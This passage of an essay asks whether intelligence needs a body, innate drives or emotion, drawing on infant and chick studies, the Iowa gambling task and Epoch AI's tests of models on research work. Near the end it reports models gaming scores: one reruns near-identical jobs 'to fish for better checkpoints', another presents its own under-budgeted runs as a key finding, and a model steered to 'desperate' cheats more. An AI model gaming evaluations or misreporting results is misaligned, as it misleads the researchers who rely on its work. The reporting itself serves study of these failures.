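They also say that an LLM reading a transcript might take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, because the transcript lacks tone of voice and facial expression. But a person reading the same transcript would usually recognise the threat anyway, so recognising it must depend on knowing how people behave. The person got much of that knowledge from living among people, while an LLM has to get it from their writing.

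The mathematical results refute the claim that every intelligent system needs its own evolved senses and limbs, but they leave open whether mathematics could have started without creatures that had them. Bakshi cites a theory that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, and mathematicians do talk about spaces, paths and smoothness. LLMs learned from what those people wrote, so perhaps a reasoner doesn't need a body itself but has to learn from creatures that have one. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it is a counterexample only in the narrow domain of board games.

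They also cast doubt on the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Seeing is about as old as moving, but computers became good at recognising objects in the 2010s, soon after researchers labelled millions of photographs. Nobody has a comparable record of what people's hands feel while chopping an onion. The availability of training data seems to be at least as good a predictor of which skills machines acquire as the age of the skill.

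### Learning from a small amount of experience

Children are much more convincing evidence for the second claim, because they learn so much from so little. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and her colleagues moved cardboard shapes in front of 40 babies, who were about nine minutes old on average. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features jumbled. Later experiments suggest that newborns are drawn to any pattern with more in its top half, so the inborn preference may be very crude. Even a crude bias could keep a baby looking at faces while her cortex learns about them, as Byrnes suggests.

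Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and his colleagues that shows how far such crude cues might go, without genes having to specify hands, gazes or objects such as onions. The model starts with a detector for one thing moving another. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector's signals can train the system to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a system that can find hands and faces can then learn which way eyes are pointing. A child who can follow her mother's gaze to an onion has a good chance of learning what "onion" means.

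Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that babies start with "core knowledge" of objects, places, numbers, shapes, other agents and social partners. In a 1985 experiment, she, Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back like a drawbridge towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen appeared to pass straight through the box than when it stopped, as if they expected the box to block it. But by five months, they could have learned this from watching solid objects.

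AI researchers can test whether learning alone could produce core knowledge. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and their colleagues at Meta trained a network with no built-in knowledge of objects to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, then tested it on scenes like those from the infant experiments. Even versions trained on only one week of video did better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared vision networks with chicks that had hatched in chambers where they saw a single object on a screen. The chicks could later recognise the object from new angles. The researchers trained standard vision networks on simulations of what a chick would have seen, and the networks could do the same. These results show that a learner can quickly acquire some core knowledge without inheriting it, though babies and chicks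 may still inherit it.

Language is where the gap looks widest. A common upper estimate is that children hear 100 million words by the age of 13. The Chinese company Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

(36 × 10^12 × 0.75) / 10^8 = 270,000

Much of Qwen3's text is computer code or in languages that a given child never hears, so this compares totals, not what each learner needs to learn to speak. LeCun objects that it also leaves out what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if each of the 2 million fibres in her optic nerves carries one byte per second, she has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as 36 trillion tokens. But most of what she sees is almost the same as what she saw a moment earlier, and blind children learn to talk well.

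Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. In the first year, the winner had a better overall score than some models trained on trillions of words. The score came mainly from tests of grammar and simple understanding, which don't measure harder abilities such as proving theorems. The winning model was also trained on the same text many times. In 2024 contestants could train on images as well as text, since children also learn from what they see, but no entry using images beat the organisers' own models. So a child's amount of data can be enough to learn most of a language's grammar without any innate drives, but nobody has shown that it is enough to learn the rest of what a 13-year-old knows.

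In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy had worn on his head, at intervals, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, it was right 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It did this without any interest in people or wish to communicate. But the boy had both, and his drives helped to shape the training data, because he decided where the camera pointed and his parents named the things he was looking at.

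The same is true of the whole internet, since people wrote down what interested them. If drives make learning efficient mainly by selecting good experience, engineers can sometimes train an AI on data that human drives have already selected, instead of giving it drives of its own.

People may also need so little data because they have a better general method of learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew this conclusion in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said evolution could well have prepared us for seeing and walking, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too new for evolution to have prepared us for them. The general method would also have evolved, but it would be an algorithm that engineers might find independently, rather than a set of instincts about the ancestral world.

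### Whether good decisions need emotion

The third claim comes largely from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could talk sensibly about hypothetical decisions. But in his own life he would spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job and his savings. He described these disasters without apparent distress. Damasio concluded that Elliot decided badly because he felt so little. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, past outcomes leave bodily feelings attached to the options that led to them, and a faint unease about an option rules it out before we begin to reason about it.

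To test the idea, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, each from any of four decks. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ:

| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
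| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tend to start with A and B and then move to C and D. Patients with damage like Elliot's keep returning to A and B. In 1997 the team also measured how much players' hands sweated. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when reaching for them. The patients never sweated more before reaching for a bad deck. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

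Later work has weakened the interpretation of that last result. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually did know which decks were better, so there was less need to explain their choices by an unconscious feeling. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that decks A and B pay generously at first, so players have to give up an early preference. In 2005 they rearranged the cards so that the big losses came early, and patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty with the original game may have been in giving up their early preference. Other researchers found that people with a disease that prevents the normal sweating and changes in heart rate played well. Healthy players also like deck B more than Damasio's theory would suggest.

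Elliot's life remains hard to explain without supposing that he had lost something important. The gambling task just doesn't show that it was a feeling in the body. It could have been an up-to-date estimate of how good each option was. A program can keep such an estimate, *V*, for each deck and adjust it after every card:

*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (result − *V*)

If *V* for deck B has climbed to 60 and the next card gains $100 but loses $1,250, the net result is −1,150 and *V* falls to 60 − 121 = −61. The program now ranks another deck higher, without any bodily reaction such as sweating hands.

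Sutskever used a case much like Elliot's to make this connection in his conversation with Patel. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total reward a system can expect from its current situation. Sutskever suggested that emotions might be a value function that evolution built into us. LLMs often get a score only when they finish a task. A model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing until the end, while a person would feel uneasy after a hundred and try something else.

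Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, gives a reason to think that any agent with limited time needs some shortcut of this kind. No designer can list the right response to every situation, and an animal that tried to calculate how each action would affect its reproductive success would never get anything done. This argument applies to agents in general, so it supports the strong version of the claim, but only for value estimates, and AlphaZero learned one by playing against itself. If Sutskever's suggestion is right, it gives AI developers a reason to build better value functions, but not to copy fear or pride.

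Copying emotions could also make decisions worse. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it much more likely to cheat, and people do foolish things out of desperation too. Elliot's case suggests that feeling too little ruins decisions, but evolution tuned our emotions to help our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason why the same tuning would suit a mathematician or a grocery agent.

### People with different drives

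In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates the innate drives that an intelligent mind might need from those it could do without. He puts social instincts, such as guilt, loyalty and sympathy, in the second group. His main evidence is that people with unusual social instincts can be as intelligent as anyone else. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood science, language and other people and could carry out elaborate plans. He thinks we would not hesitate to call an AI generally intelligent if it could do everything such a person can. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who has no working amygdala and feels very little fear.

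These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't need all the usual human motives. They are weaker evidence that it needs none, because all these people have most of the usual drives. They feel hunger and pain, and as babies they probably looked at faces. Even SM panicked when researchers had her breathe air with a lot of carbon dioxide in it. They also grew up among people with ordinary social instincts, who taught them to speak and read. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human intelligence belongs more to groups, which accumulate knowledge over generations, than to individuals. One sociopath can learn calculus from a textbook, but a population of sociopaths might never have cooperated for long enough to write one. This may not matter for an LLM, because its training data already includes textbooks.

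Byrnes himself thinks a few drives could be essential. He expects any brain-like AI to need curiosity early in training, when it knows too little to see why new information would be useful. Later it could seek information as a means to its other goals. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to get a key before scoring any points. A DeepMind program that was superhuman at many other games scored nothing, because it never found a reward to learn from. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI gave a program extra reward for reaching screens it couldn't yet predict, and the program beat the average human score.

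Such curiosity can also fail. Researchers found that a program driven by it would stop exploring a maze and stay in front of a screen of random noise, which it could never learn to predict. Byrnes worries about the same problem and thinks an AI may also need an inborn tendency to attend to people, language or technology, though he says he doesn't know whether this is necessary. LLMs seem to manage without one because their developers choose the text they learn from. Engineers invented the drive that worked in the game, so its success supports the claim that some learners need drives, but not the claim that drives have to evolve.

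### Why models struggle with open-ended research

The best current evidence that AI lacks something comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements an employee would have to meet. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

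In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one of these models solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted.

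People who think intelligence depends on evolved drives have a natural explanation for these failures. Curious people get bored with old ideas, proud people are ashamed to hand in a first draft, and people who care about a question notice when an answer is surprising. On this view, a system with none of these feelings has no reason to do more than the task appears to require.

Training could explain the same failures. Researchers publish finished papers and throw away the bad drafts, so the training data contains few examples of people changing their minds. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and Lean proofs, but not for judgments about which result matters. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If developers used such graders in training, the model may have learned to satisfy them instead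 of the user.

The design of the tasks may also explain some of the gap. Epoch's employees have spent months learning what their colleagues and readers find interesting, while a model gets a description and some files. Without that experience, a talented new employee might also emphasise the wrong finding.

Hong's results favour training over missing drives as the explanation for the gap, though not decisively. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in the November report, while its predecessor averaged 65 per cent in October. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave the new model drives such as pride or boredom. If the two scores are comparable, ordinary development closed about half of the remaining gap. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 per cent, so progress on such tasks isn't automatic.

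*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch, in which two models each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a new training technique. The aim was to match the improvement from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It is difficult to describe this as a lack of motivation, because the models went to some trouble to get a high score, as scientists under pressure to publish sometimes do, when the researchers wanted a discovery.

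Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably memorised the paper, but they still fell short of its results. A lack of curiosity might explain why a model doesn't come up with an idea, but not why it can't make a known idea work. One of these models, Fable 5.1, began to implement the published method and stopped after several bad results. With a better value function it might have continued, so this failure fits Sutskever's diagnosis quite well.

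No existing study separates the explanations, but an experiment could. Researchers would start with several copies of one model and change three things independently. Some copies would get extra training on complete records of research projects, including abandoned drafts. Some would get an additional internal signal, such as a reward for surprising results or an estimate of how the project was going. Some would get a much fuller briefing about what Epoch's readers want to know. Every copy would have the same computing time, and experts would grade new projects without knowing which copy produced them. The problem would be task design if the briefing alone closed the gap, or training data if the records did.

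If the internal signal helped most, that would give the intelligence conclusion some support, but only the part claiming that good research needs something like a drive. To find out whether an *evolved* drive is special, researchers would have to compare a signal modelled on human curiosity or pride with one that engineers had designed from scratch. If the human-like signal worked better, that would be a good reason to use it, but it wouldn't show that intelligence requires it, because researchers would have compared only two signals.

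A much cheaper experiment would help. Researchers could ask a model for ten separate attempts at each task and have an Epoch employee choose the best. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the standard, at least one of the ten will meet it about 65 per cent of the time. In that case the model would be able to do the work but unable to recognise when it had, as someone who blames missing emotions should expect. If none of a hundred attempts was good enough, choosing better among them would not help.
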